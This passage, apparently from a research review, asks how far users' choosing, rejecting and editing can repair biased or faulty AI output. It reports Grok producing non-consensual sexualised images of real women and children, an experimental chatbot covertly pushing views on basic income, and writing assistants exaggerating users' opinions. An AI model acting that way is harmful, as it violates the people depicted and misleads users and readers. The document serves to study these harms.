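Biased assistants may have much less influence in ordinary conversations. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and had American voters use it for four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly divided 3,160 of these voters into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

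The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the open conversation moved it by 0.36. If everyone who supported a basic income of $1,500 a month had voted for it in a referendum, the covert arguments would have changed the vote by 1 percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation would have changed it by 21.

Users noticed the covert arguments to some extent. They rated their chatbot as slightly more biased than users of the ordinary chatbot rated theirs, and they were slightly less willing to keep using it.

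The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers added news stories and conversation starters about the economy. This low exposure explains only part of why the hidden instruction shifted views less than the open conversation did. Among people who completed the final survey, the hidden instruction raised the share who saw at least one argument about basic income by 51 percentage points. If those people's views had shifted as much as views did in the open conversation, the average shift would have been about 0.18 standard deviations (0.51 × 0.36). The actual shift was less than a fifth of that.

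### Why the experiments disagree

One likely reason is that the covert arguments were brief. In a typical conversation that mentioned basic income, the sentences about it totalled 54 words, against 212 words of argument in the open conversation. The covert arguments also appeared in answers to questions about something else. By contrast, someone writing an essay on the death penalty is already thinking about it, and each suggestion bears on what they are about to say.

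The effect of the covert arguments may also fade with time. It was larger among people who had a natural opening for one within a day of the survey (0.099 standard deviations) than among those who had one within a week (0.059), though Velez and colleagues caution that these groups may differ in other ways. Persuasion does not always fade quickly. In a separate test, they paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that either praised it or gave both sides. The praise moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.101 remained three weeks later.

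How researchers measure opinion can also affect the result. A person can move half a point on a five-point scale without going from opposing a policy to supporting it, so a count of votes can miss a real shift. But Velez and colleagues used the same questions for the open conversation and the covert arguments, so the choice of measure cannot explain why the conversation had so much more effect. On their five-point scale, the open conversation moved people by 0.49 points, about as much as the biased autocomplete did in Williams-Ceci's first experiment.

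The most important difference between these studies may be who wrote the text. Velez's participants read what the chatbot wrote, whereas Williams-Ceci's participants had to state their own position while the assistant suggested ways to finish their sentences. Nobody in these studies used a biased autocomplete for eight weeks, so the results do not show whether its influence would build up or wear off.

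The weak effect of covert argument is reassuring about chatbots that slip political views into unrelated conversations, but less so for people who use AI to write about the issue itself, because their situation is much closer to the essay writers'.

### Bias that remains after the AI has gone

A biased assistant can also affect decisions that people later make without it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) asked participants to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of dark and light cells. A majority of one colour meant disease, and a majority of the other meant health. An AI system gave correct advice except on pictures with 40% dark cells, where it was always wrong.

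In their second experiment, people who had this advice misjudged 35% of those pictures, while people without it misjudged 6%. Nobody had AI advice for the last 25 pictures, but people who had used it earlier still got 18% of the 40% pictures wrong, compared with 5% for those who had never had it. They also leaned towards the AI's mistaken answer on new pictures with equal numbers of dark and light cells, where no answer was right.

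Doing the task alone first did not protect people from the AI's mistakes. In the third experiment, participants who began without AI misjudged 7% of the difficult pictures, but 37% once they had its advice. Those who began with AI made about as many errors after the advice was removed as they had made with it. Four in five participants said they had noticed mistakes in the AI's advice.

The same researchers later tested whether a warning would help, in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026). They told some participants in one experiment that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, and gave some participants in a second experiment a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often participants misjudged the type of picture on which the AI was always wrong.

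| Experiment | With the AI | Afterwards, without it |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, second experiment | 35% | 18% |
| 2023, third experiment | 37% | 33% |
| 2026, first experiment, no warning | 29% | 19% |
| 2026, first experiment, told "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2026, second experiment, no warning | about 30% | about 28% |
| 2026, second experiment, general warning | about 17% | about 14% |

The warnings seem to have cut errors by about half, though in the first 2026 experiment the difference after the AI was removed was not statistically significant on its own. In a third experiment, people who were warned still made more errors than people who had no AI. The warnings did not clearly change how people judged the new, evenly mixed pictures.

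Warnings may have worked better here than in the essay experiments because participants could see from the cells that the AI was wrong. A writer who learns that an assistant is biased against the death penalty cannot as easily work out what they would have thought without its suggestions.

These experiments were short, and the unaided pictures came straight after the aided ones, so some participants may have needed time to start paying attention again. The drop from 35% to 18% fits that explanation, but errors persisted in the third experiment, which fits better with people having learned a wrong rule.

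Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, found a similar effect even when people always gave their own answer first. Participants judged whether a set of 12 faces was, on average, more sad or more happy. They then saw the answer of an AI system that called the faces sad too often, and could change their own. Half of the sets were actually more sad. Participants called 49.9% of the sets sad before they began working with the AI, and by the last round their initial answers had risen to 61.4% sad. People who saw other humans' answers instead showed no such drift. Answering first therefore prevents the AI's answer to that question from influencing the user's initial judgement, but the AI's answers to earlier questions can still bias it.

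Glickman and Sharot also tested Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. White men appeared in 85% of the pictures it made of financial managers. Participants looked at six faces at a time and chose the person most likely to be a financial manager. They chose white men 32% of the time before seeing the AI's pictures and 38% afterwards. The share did not rise among people who looked at abstract patterns instead, and the result held in a follow-up experiment. The researchers did not test how long the effect lasts.

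People can learn good judgement from AI in the same way. When participants in another task estimated how many dots were moving to the right, practice with an accurate algorithm reduced their own average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. But they were poor at telling when an algorithm was harming them. They believed the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than a biased one, although both had influenced them equally.

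### Skills that fade or never form

In her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating most of a job can make the rest of it harder for people to do. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave people to watch the machine and handle whatever it cannot. Operators who no longer do the routine work lose practice, but they must still step in when something unusual goes wrong, which is when they need the most skill. They may therefore need more training than before. Bainbridge added that the first people to supervise an automated system often learned the job by doing it by hand, while their successors may never do so.

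The argument also applies to user review. A translator who only checks machine translations may become slower to notice a wrong idiom and less able to replace it. Two of the four steps of a correction, noticing a fault and repairing it, would then be less likely to succeed, even if the translator checked as carefully as ever.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that professionals lose skill in this way. It studied 19 experienced doctors who performed colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera, at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. In the three months before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4%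 in the examinations they did without AI.

If loss of skill caused the whole drop, the doctors lost that skill very fast. But the study compared two periods, and the patients or working conditions may have changed between them. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more rushed or tired. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, less often than without it in the first period, so something other than dependence on the AI may have lowered detection. The study is a reason to monitor doctors' unaided performance, but it does not establish that AI made them worse.

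In a randomised experiment, Anthropic researchers Shen and Tamkin tested whether AI keeps people from learning a new skill (*How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, 2026). They had 52 programmers, most of them junior, complete tasks with an unfamiliar Python library. Half could use an AI assistant. In a quiz soon afterwards, those with the assistant scored 50% on average and those without it 67%. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but this difference was not statistically significant.

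The gap was largest on questions about finding and fixing errors in code, the skill a programmer most needs to review what an AI has written. But the experiment was small, covered one library and tested people almost immediately. It cannot show whether the AI users would have caught up with more practice, or whether experienced programmers would lose skills they already had.

How people used the assistant may also have mattered. Those who asked it to explain ideas tended to do well on the quiz, while those who handed it the whole task tended to do badly. However, participants chose how to use it, so the ones who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn from the start.

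## What choosing, rejecting and editing repair

Users who notice a fault can choose another draft, reject the output and ask again, or edit the draft they have. How much each helps depends on what caused the fault and on how well the user can recognise a sound result.

### Choosing among drafts

Suppose a writing assistant offers an employer five drafts of a job advertisement, and each draft has a 30% chance of containing a fault. If the faults are independent, the chance that all five drafts are faulty is 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, so the employer almost always has a sound draft to choose. If instead the model has learned a mistaken rule that spoils every draft for 30% of requests and none for the rest, a single draft still has a 30% chance of a fault, but the chance that all five are faulty is also 30%.

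Real models probably fall somewhere between. Let s be the share of requests for which every draft has the fault, and let q be the chance of a fault in each draft for the other requests. The chance that k drafts are all faulty is then

s + (1 − s) × qᵏ.

With s = 20% and q = 12.5%, one draft is faulty 30% of the time, as before. Two drafts are both faulty 21% of the time, and five are all faulty 20% of the time. Most of the reduction comes from the second draft, and no number of drafts can bring the figure below 20%.

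Models often give the same answer when run again. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) had language models stand in for individual voters and compared five runs of each model. Claude cast the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of voters, and Meta's Llama did so for 84% to 90%. The error for the worst-represented group was about the same with five runs as with one.

Drafts that differ in wording may still share a mistake. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, asked eight models 1,171 mathematics and multiple-choice questions, eight times each, and measured how often two wrong answers to the same question matched. On 500 mathematics problems, wrong answers from one version of Qwen3 matched 30% of the time with its reasoning mode off and 49% with it on. Reasoning raised the figure in all ten such comparisons. It also reduced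 the number of wrong answers, so users are still better off with it. But when a model repeats its mistake, users don't see the disagreement between drafts that would alert them that something is wrong.

A formula in *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a paper on competition mathematics, expresses the cost of shared mistakes when people take the most common of several answers. If the errors of any two attempts have an average correlation of ρ, then N attempts are worth only

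N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.3, eight attempts count as 2.6. Telling the model to use a different strategy on each attempt seems an obvious remedy, but it did not work.

Users could also collect drafts from different models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested this with 15 models and multiple-choice legal questions. When several models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Taking the most common answer gave 84.3% accuracy, below the best single model's 90.5%. Yet at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. A lawyer who could recognise the right answer would therefore gain a lot from seeing all 15 answers, while a layperson who trusted the majority would do better to use one good model.

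Choosing a sound draft requires the same knowledge as noticing a fault. An employer who picks among five drafts for their style will publish a faulty one 30% of the time, unless style is correlated with soundness. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, people whose shortlist included both a right and a wrong answer usually chose a wrong one.

### Asking again for a picture

A user who discards a flawed output avoids its flaws but still needs a picture or a letter, and may ask the model for another. Image generators are a good way to test whether asking again helps, because researchers can repeat a request hundreds of times and count what appears in the images.

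Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, asked Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 for photorealistic pictures of "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", sending each wording to each model 400 times. More than 96% of the 3,200 images showed people who looked white. If 4% of images show someone else and each attempt is independent, a user who wants a picture of a person who doesn't look white needs 25 attempts on average, and has a 66% chance of getting none in ten. Switching models would change the usual gender, because Gemini produced mostly women and GPT mostly men, but not the usual skin colour.

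Stereotypes about jobs can be just as persistent. For *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), Gupta and Brown generated 8,000 images of people in 20 occupations with four versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model. Men appeared in 76.4% of the images. Between 97% and 100% of programmers were men, depending on the model version, although 22% of American programmers are women. Between 82% and 99% of scientists were also men, while women make up 48% of the American workforce in that category.

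Gupta and Brown used five neutral wordings, such as "a photo of a" and "a headshot of a" followed by the occupation. The share of men varied more between wordings in the newest generation than in the oldest, with an average standard deviation of 13.3 percentage points against 9.6. Some of this variation is noise, because with only 20 images per wording, chance alone could produce a standard deviation of about 9.5 points where 76% of the images show men. Neutral rewording may therefore shift a picture's stereotype less than these figures suggest, and users can't know in advance which wording will help.

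### Naming what the picture should show

A user can then ask for the missing group by name, but early image generators often failed to follow such requests. *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) reports that Stable Diffusion, when asked for "a white poor person", produced mostly people with darker skin. When asked for an African man and his mansion, it drew a simple hut or a broken building. Adding "from diverse cultures" produced more varied software developers and flight attendants but did not change the stereotyped pictures of terrorists.

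OpenAI's DALL·E had safeguards that gave people in occupational pictures a range of skin tones. But when prompted for "a disabled woman leading a meeting", it still showed the woman listening to someone else in charge. Bianchi and colleagues chose these examples to show what could go wrong, so the examples are weak evidence of how often it did.

*IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens, using 1,831 sets of three requests. Each set describes the same scene with an attribute left unspecified, with the stereotypical attribute, and with the opposite one. A set might ask for a mover, a man mover and a woman mover. Another AI model judged which attribute each image showed.

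With neutral requests, the image generator Qwen-Image produced the stereotype 52% of the time and its opposite 5% of the time. Explicit requests for the stereotype succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 48% for requests for its opposite. The gap was widest in scenes where all three neutral images had shown the stereotype. In those scenes, requests for the stereotype succeeded 97% of the time and requests for its opposite 54%, and 31% of the images meant to show the opposite showed the stereotype. When Dai and colleagues asked for "a woman mover helping with relocation", every image they sampled showed a man.

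In that last result, the failures evidently cluster in particular scenes, as in the calculation for drafts, so some users who regenerate will succeed at once and others will keep getting the wrong picture. If each attempt instead had an independent 54% chance of success, three attempts would all fail only about 10% of the time.

The 52% figure overstates how often ordinary requests produce stereotypes, because Dai and colleagues kept only the 1,831 of 4,705 sets whose neutral images had leaned towards a stereotype. This selection does not explain the gap between the two kinds of explicit request, because the gap was just as wide in a fresh batch of images. It also appeared in Stable Diffusion 3. The researchers tested OpenAI's newer GPT Image 2 and Google's Nano Banana 2 only with neutral requests, and both leaned towards the stereotypes about as strongly as Qwen-Image. However, GPT Image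 2 matched the neutral description in 99.6% of its images, against 87.5% for Qwen-Image, so it may also follow explicit requests better.

Asking generally for diversity is less precise and can replace one imbalance with another. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (Raza, Powers and colleagues, 2025) compared neutral requests with requests for diversity in five image generators, using ten pictures for each combination of model, job and type of request. When asked for diversity, Grok-2 went from drawing no women as chief executives to drawing only women, and Google's Imagen 4.0 went from drawing only white chief executives to drawing no white ones. FLUX.1 drew only women as nurses with both types of request. Ten pictures per group are too few to make the exact shares reliable, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

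A wording that works in one setting may also fail in another. *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (2026) found that all the commercial generators it tested produced more stereotypes in comics and storyboards than in photographs. Nano Banana 2's bias score for English requests was 27.5 percentage points higher in comics. Korean requests generally produced more stereotypes than English ones, so a Korean speaker may have more to correct than an English speaker using the same tool.

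Rewording a request also requires the user to know which stereotype it evokes. Dai and colleagues tested this indirectly by using software to adjust neutral requests before they reached the generator. When the software was given the stereotype each request evoked, a combined score for bias and accuracy improved by up to 9.5 points. When it had to look up the likely stereotype, the score improved by at most 2.9 points. A user who has not thought about who gets drawn as a mover is in a similar position to the software in the second case.

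Text is easier to redirect than images. In the IssueBench tests, chatbots argued almost any side on request. A writer can also change a single sentence, while someone who dislikes a face in a generated picture usually has to ask the model for a new one.

### Editing an opinion until it fits

The most direct test of editing is *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026), by Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues. In the main study, 1,501 British adults each considered three political proposals, such as making COVID-19 vaccination compulsory. They rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons, and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words.

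Then Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT wrote another paragraph for them, working from the person's rating, their list of reasons or their whole paragraph, selected at random. The researchers asked participants to edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, and then to choose between it and their own. This gave people much better conditions for review than they usually have. They were checking a statement of their own opinion, which they had just written down themselves. Their own paragraph was also already finished, so choosing the AI's version saved them no work.

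Participants edited the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time. Most edits were light. The typical edited paragraph scored 0.96 for similarity to the original, where 1 means identical. They preferred the AI's version in 63% of cases and their own in 16%, and had no preference in the rest. About half of those who preferred the AI's version said it expressed their opinion better than they had.

A separate group of 10,017 readers then rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI had written any of them. About ten people read each paragraph on average. The main comparison included the writers' edits and excluded cases where the writer preferred their own paragraph, so it measured what remained in text that writers had approved.

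Readers rated the AI-assisted writers as more extreme in their views (by 4.5 points on a 100-point scale), more confident (7.8 points), more optimistic (9.6 points) and less angry (3.7 points). They also rated their paragraphs as clearer (9.5 points) and more informative (23.4 points). With AI, the odds that readers placed a writer in a higher bracket were 5.3 times as great for education and 4.4 times as great for income. Röttger and colleagues compared the ratings with what the writers had said about themselves and found that AI made readers' impressions less accurate.

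A shift of 4.5 points in perceived extremity is small for any one paragraph, but writers still considered it a fault. When the researchers asked them how acceptable various changes would be, with 50 as neutral, seeming clearer scored 81 and seeming more extreme scored 35. A small shift in the same direction across millions of texts could also make the public look more divided than it is.

Readers' ratings changed less when the model had the writer's full paragraph to work from. Across the 20 traits that readers rated on 100-point scales, the average change was 10.5 points when the model saw only the writer's rating and 10.2 when it saw the list of reasons. It fell to 6.0 when the model was asked to "improve" the full paragraph and 4.8 when it was asked to "rewrite" it. People who write a draft first and ask AI to revise it therefore have less to correct, but they lose much of the time AI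 might have saved them.

### Warnings, instructions and better selection

Writers might have left the unwelcome changes in because they did not know about them. Röttger's team tested this with 669 new writers. Before editing the AI's paragraph, and again before choosing a version, some of them read a message that AI tends to make people's political opinions seem more extreme and less open to change. Others read about welcome changes, such as greater clarity, or about both kinds. None of the messages reliably changed how often writers edited the paragraph or preferred the AI's version.

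Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance is an unlikely explanation. They have good evidence that writers were not simply unaware of the general tendency, but a writer can believe the warning and still not see that a given paragraph overstates their view. The warning did not point to any sentence, and the researchers themselves needed about ten readers per paragraph to measure the change. A warning that marked the two strongest phrases might have worked better.

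In a further study with 769 writers and 2,543 readers, the team tried to fix the problem in the model. They first added a 113-word instruction to preserve the writer's stance. The AI's effect on perceived extremity was 6.2 points with the instruction and 7.4 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

They then tried automating the choice among drafts. The AI wrote ten paragraphs for each request. One trained model predicted how extreme readers would find each paragraph. A second used the writer's list of reasons to predict how extreme readers would find the writer's own paragraph. The system picked the draft whose score was closest to the writer's predicted score, penalizing drafts that were too extreme more heavily than drafts that were too moderate.

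This cut the effect on extremity by 54.6%, to 3.4 points. It worked where ordinary choice often fails because the drafts differed in the relevant way and the system had been trained to recognize that difference from thousands of readers' ratings, which no individual writer has.

However, writers liked the selected drafts less. They preferred the AI's version to their own 58.9% of the time without the system and 48.8% with it. Readers tend to see confident, clear writing as more extreme, so choosing less extreme drafts also reduced the gains in confidence and clarity by about 27% each. A writer choosing their favorite of the same ten drafts might therefore pick one of the more extreme ones.

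### Do writers knowingly accept the trade?

One reply is that the writers knowingly accepted a little exaggeration in order to sound clear and confident, as a politician might accept a speechwriter's bolder phrase. On this view, the AI's paragraphs had no fault that the writers wanted to fix, and forcing them to use more modest drafts would be paternalistic. This view fits both the drop in preference when the system chose less extreme drafts and the failure of the warnings.

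The results are also consistent with writers not being able to see the exaggeration in the text. People who call a change unacceptable and then approve text that contains it may have weighed the exaggeration against the clarity, or they may have noticed only the clarity. The experiments cannot distinguish these explanations. Researchers would have to show writers how readers had judged their particular paragraph and see whether the writers still approved it.

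Even a writer's fully informed consent would not address the effects on readers. In one follow-up study, 802 readers each received 20 pence and could pass any of it to the author of a paragraph. They were told that the researchers would triple the money and that the author could return some. Readers passed on 1.56 pence more when the author had used AI. In another follow-up study, with 7,996 readers, AI-assisted paragraphs moved opinions 1.41 points further than the writers' own. Both effects were larger for the pairs of paragraphs that readers in the main study had rated most differently, and the most similar pairs showed no clear difference in persuasion.

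Röttger and colleagues take this as a sign that the distortion itself increases trust and persuades readers. The quality of the writing may also explain the result. AI changed readers' impressions most when people's own paragraphs were weak, so the largest differences were probably between polished AI text and poor unaided text.

The researchers say that people may edit more carefully when their job or reputation is at stake, and that results may differ for other kinds of writing and in other countries. They tested three models from mid-2025, and newer ones may distort opinions differently. Still, all three shifted readers' impressions in largely the same direction, so the pattern did not depend on one company's design. The researchers conclude that human review offers "at best a weak safeguard" against more opinionated political writing.

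### Who does the repairing

Some users have more to correct than others, and *What the Harm?* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2024) measured this difference in machine translation. English sentences such as "I am a friend" do not show whether the speaker is a man or a woman, but Italian, Spanish and German often require a masculine or feminine form, and Google Translate mostly used the masculine. A woman who translates her CV may therefore have to correct nearly every noun and adjective that describes her, while a man can leave them unchanged.

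Eighty-eight people, most of them professional translators, corrected the same machine translations into either feminine or masculine forms. No one saw the same sentence twice. On average, a set of 250 sentences took 2 hours 27 minutes to correct into the feminine and 1 hour 8 minutes into the masculine. Participants changed 221 of the sentences for the feminine and only 64 for the masculine. They made about four times as many edits for the feminine on average, though this varied greatly between texts, languages and groups of participants.

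The gap was smaller when the English showed the person's gender, as in "She was appointed". Correcting those sentences into the feminine took 36% longer than into the masculine. For a set of mostly job-related sentences that left the gender open, professionals took almost three times as long for the feminine as for the masculine. Italian high-school students corrected the same set faster than the professionals, but the feminine took them more than four times as long as the masculine. The students changed little apart from the gendered words, so their times may be a better measure of the extra time the bias causes.

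The customer or the translator bears the cost of this extra work, not the company whose system made the errors. Using typical rates, Savoldi and colleagues calculated that a translator who charges by the amount of editing would ask €202.63 to correct 5,629 words into the feminine and €177.30 into the masculine, so the customer would pay 14% more for the feminine. A translator who charges by the word would ask €177.30 for either and do the extra work unpaid.

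The gap was probably wider in the experiment than it would be for most documents, because every sentence contained at least one word with a gender to translate, and most documents have fewer such words. But the researchers told participants which gender to produce, so nobody had to notice the error on their own. Someone with a weak grasp of Italian may miss it and send off a CV that describes her as a man.

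Users who have more errors to correct may also leave more of them uncorrected. In the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, people flagged fewer errors when they had to supply the correction themselves. If translators respond the same way to unpaid work, feminine texts will keep more of their mistakes. Savoldi and colleagues raise this possibility but did not test it. An average repair rate for all users would hide such a difference.

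### How the power to edit makes people accept more

Being able to edit a system's output also affects whether people use the system at all. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) studied this with a statistical model that predicted how well American high-school students had done on a mathematics test. Participants knew nine facts about each student, earned more money for more accurate predictions, and knew that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

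In the first experiment, 288 people made predictions for 20 students. Among those who had to rely entirely on either the model or themselves, only 32% chose the model. The share was 76% among those who could adjust each of the model's predictions by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% among those who could overrule half of its predictions.

The size of the permitted change hardly mattered. In the second experiment, 47% of people chose a model they could not adjust. The figure was 71% when they could move its predictions by up to 10 percentiles, 71% for 5 and 68% for 2. A change of 2 percentiles can barely reduce an average error of 17.5. Participants did not use the full adjustment they were allowed, and those with a limit of 2 moved the predictions by 1.3 on average.

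A third experiment measured how people felt after using the model. Those who could adjust it were more satisfied with the process and had more confidence in the model relative to themselves. They were also more willing to give up control later. When offered a choice of methods for a second round, 30% of them chose to follow the model without changes, compared with 12% of those who had not been able to adjust it.

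People who could adjust the model's predictions made better predictions, but mainly because more of them used the model. In the second round, those who made limited adjustments were wrong by 17.9 percentiles on average, about the same as those who left the model's predictions alone (18.2). Those who adjusted freely did worse (20.3), and those who relied on their own judgement did worst (24.5). People chose among these methods, so the groups may have differed in ability. But the researchers randomly offered people either limited or unlimited adjustment, and those offered limited adjustment did better.

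Dietvorst and colleagues present this as good news for organisations that want staff to use accurate algorithms. They caution that people who have information the algorithm lacks may do better with more freedom to adjust its forecasts. They did not test generative AI or a model with a social bias, and forecasting test scores leaves less room for creative changes than editing a paragraph. Still, their results suggest that an edit button can make people happier with a system and more willing to use it, even if their edits repair very little.

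Letting users edit AI output can increase total harm, despite their repairs, if it leads more people to use the system. In the first experiment, the power to edit raised use from 32 to 76 people in every 100. If use rose that much for a system with a fault that people working alone would never introduce, users would have to repair 58% of the faults just to keep total harm from rising. In the forecasting task, the model made smaller errors than people did, so wider use was beneficial. But in the hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues, people had treated the racial groups almost equally before a biased AI advised them, so wider use of that AI would create more bias to repair.

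## Harm that falls on others or comes before review

Choosing, rejecting and editing output can fix a fault only if the user wants it gone and sees it before it does damage. Some users want the harm, and others have little reason to prevent it because somebody else will suffer it. Some output hurts people as they read it, so deleting it afterwards is too late. Other output does harm only when many people use similar material. AI agents can also act before anyone has reviewed their planned actions.

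### Users who want the harm

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the chatbot Grok. In the winter of 2025–26, people on Musk's social network X could ask Grok's public account to alter a photo, and Grok posted the result for everyone to see. Requests soared after Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, report that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. Many users had asked it to undress real women and children or put them in sexual poses.

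For its investigation, The New York Times used AI models to sort 525,000 of the images and checked a selection by hand. It estimated conservatively that 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a research and campaign group, estimated a total of just over three million from a random sample of 20,000, but it included men and children and counted anyone in underwear or swimwear. Neither method could show who had agreed to the picture. The center's sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, which scales up to about 23,000, with a range of about 18,000 to 28,000 from sampling error alone.

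The users who asked for these pictures wanted sexualised images and saw clothed ones as errors, so being able to reject a picture and ask for another helped them get what they wanted. The people in the photos could not reject the results. One woman wrote "Immediately delete this" about a picture of herself that Grok had already made public.

X first limited image generation to paying users, on 8 January. A week later it said that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The limits did not cover Grok's own app and website.

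Nine Reuters reporters tested Grok by giving it clothed photos of themselves and one another, with made-up stories in which the people pictured had not consented. According to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 in late January. The drop from 82% to 67% could be due to chance. One reporter told Grok that a colleague was shy and would hate to see himself in a bikini, then asked for a more outrageous pose to embarrass him further. Grok produced both images. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused every such request, so developers evidently can block much of this harm without relying on the user.

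In such cases, Mchangama favors punishing people who use AI to harass others over restricting the tool. Britain can already prosecute people who create such images. The threat of prosecution may deter some users, but it doesn't help a woman whose picture thousands of people have already seen, and prosecutors could hardly pursue the users behind millions of images one by one. Restricting the tool in this case also took little away from ordinary users, since they could still edit photos in other ways.

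Courts and regulators have mostly pursued the companies. In March 2026, an Amsterdam court issued a preliminary order forbidding xAI to generate or distribute images that undress people in the Netherlands without their explicit permission. Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026) calls the order one of the first rulings on xAI's responsibility for the tool. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, X may not offer Grok while it breaches the order, and the penalty is €100,000 a day, up to €10 million.

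Other cases have moved slowly. According to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom, the British online safety regulator, opened an investigation into X in January but decided in February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that by October the regulator had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and had not issued a provisional finding. The European Commission has been investigating X since 26 January. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, notes that none of the three annual risk reports X had filed under EU law assessed Grok.

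In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit material was still on the platform. In July, the Labour MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok, according to Stanciuc's *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (2026).

Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* announcement, providers may not put such systems on the market without adequate technical safeguards, and the ban also applies to those who deploy the systems for this purpose. Michael McNamara, who helped lead the Parliament's work on the law, said that victims had been "left to seek a remedy" and that the ban would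 stop the images "at source" (quoted in Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026). A day after the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular "nudification" websites were still available in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge the ban, but the sites' continued availability shows how much it depends on enforcement.

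### When someone else bears the loss

Most users mean no harm, but they may have little to lose from an error in the output. If an applicant or a patient bears the whole loss, the user has no self-interested reason to check the output, however high the error rate.

Suppose a recruiter reads AI summaries of CVs. In this invented example, 5% of the summaries leave out an important qualification, and each omission adds 20 hours to the applicant's job search. Checking a summary against the CV takes the recruiter four minutes and always reveals any omission. Each check therefore saves applicants an hour on average, 15 times as long as it takes, but the recruiter gains nothing from it unless the omission would have made the employer miss a good candidate. A recruiter acting only from self-interest would check few or no summaries, even though applicants would want every one checked.

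Conscience, professional rules and fear of complaints give people reasons to check on behalf of others. Complaints are a weak safeguard here, though, because people rarely object to a draft they have never seen. The applicant would often be the best reviewer, because they have the motive and the knowledge to spot a missing qualification.

In January 2026, Craig Guildford, then chief constable of West Midlands Police, told the UK Parliament's Home Affairs Committee that Microsoft Copilot was the source of a false item in his force's intelligence. The item concerned a football match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham that never took place. The force had used it as part of its case for keeping Maccabi's supporters away from a match at Aston Villa the previous November, and those supporters had no opportunity to correct the draft.

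The force had also relied on other evidence, so the ban might have gone ahead without the invented match. Guildford left his post within days of the admission, so people who use AI can also suffer from its errors. But this error became public only after pressure from Parliament and the press, which few job applicants or benefit claimants can count on.

### Harm done by reading

A user can delete a demeaning answer only after reading it. For *"I Wouldn't Say Offensive but..."* (2023), Gadiraju, Kane and colleagues held 19 focus groups in which 56 people with disabilities questioned a chatbot about disability and marked up its answers. The participants rarely called an answer blatantly offensive, but more often recognised subtle stereotypes they had met in their own lives and in the media, such as the disabled person who exists to inspire others or who needs an able-bodied saviour.

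These participants were good reviewers because they knew the stereotypes from experience. Many other readers would have missed the problem, and so would a filter that looks for slurs. But relying on this knowledge means the people the output demeans have to keep reading and correcting it, much as women have to do more work to correct a machine-translated CV. The study recorded what participants thought of the answers, but not how much distress the answers caused or how long it lasted.

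Even perfect review leaves this harm in place. Suppose that each faulty output does harm e to the user who reads it, and a further harm p if the user passes it on unchanged. If a share f of N outputs is faulty, and users catch and repair a share x of the faults, the total harm is

N × f × (e + p × (1 − x)).

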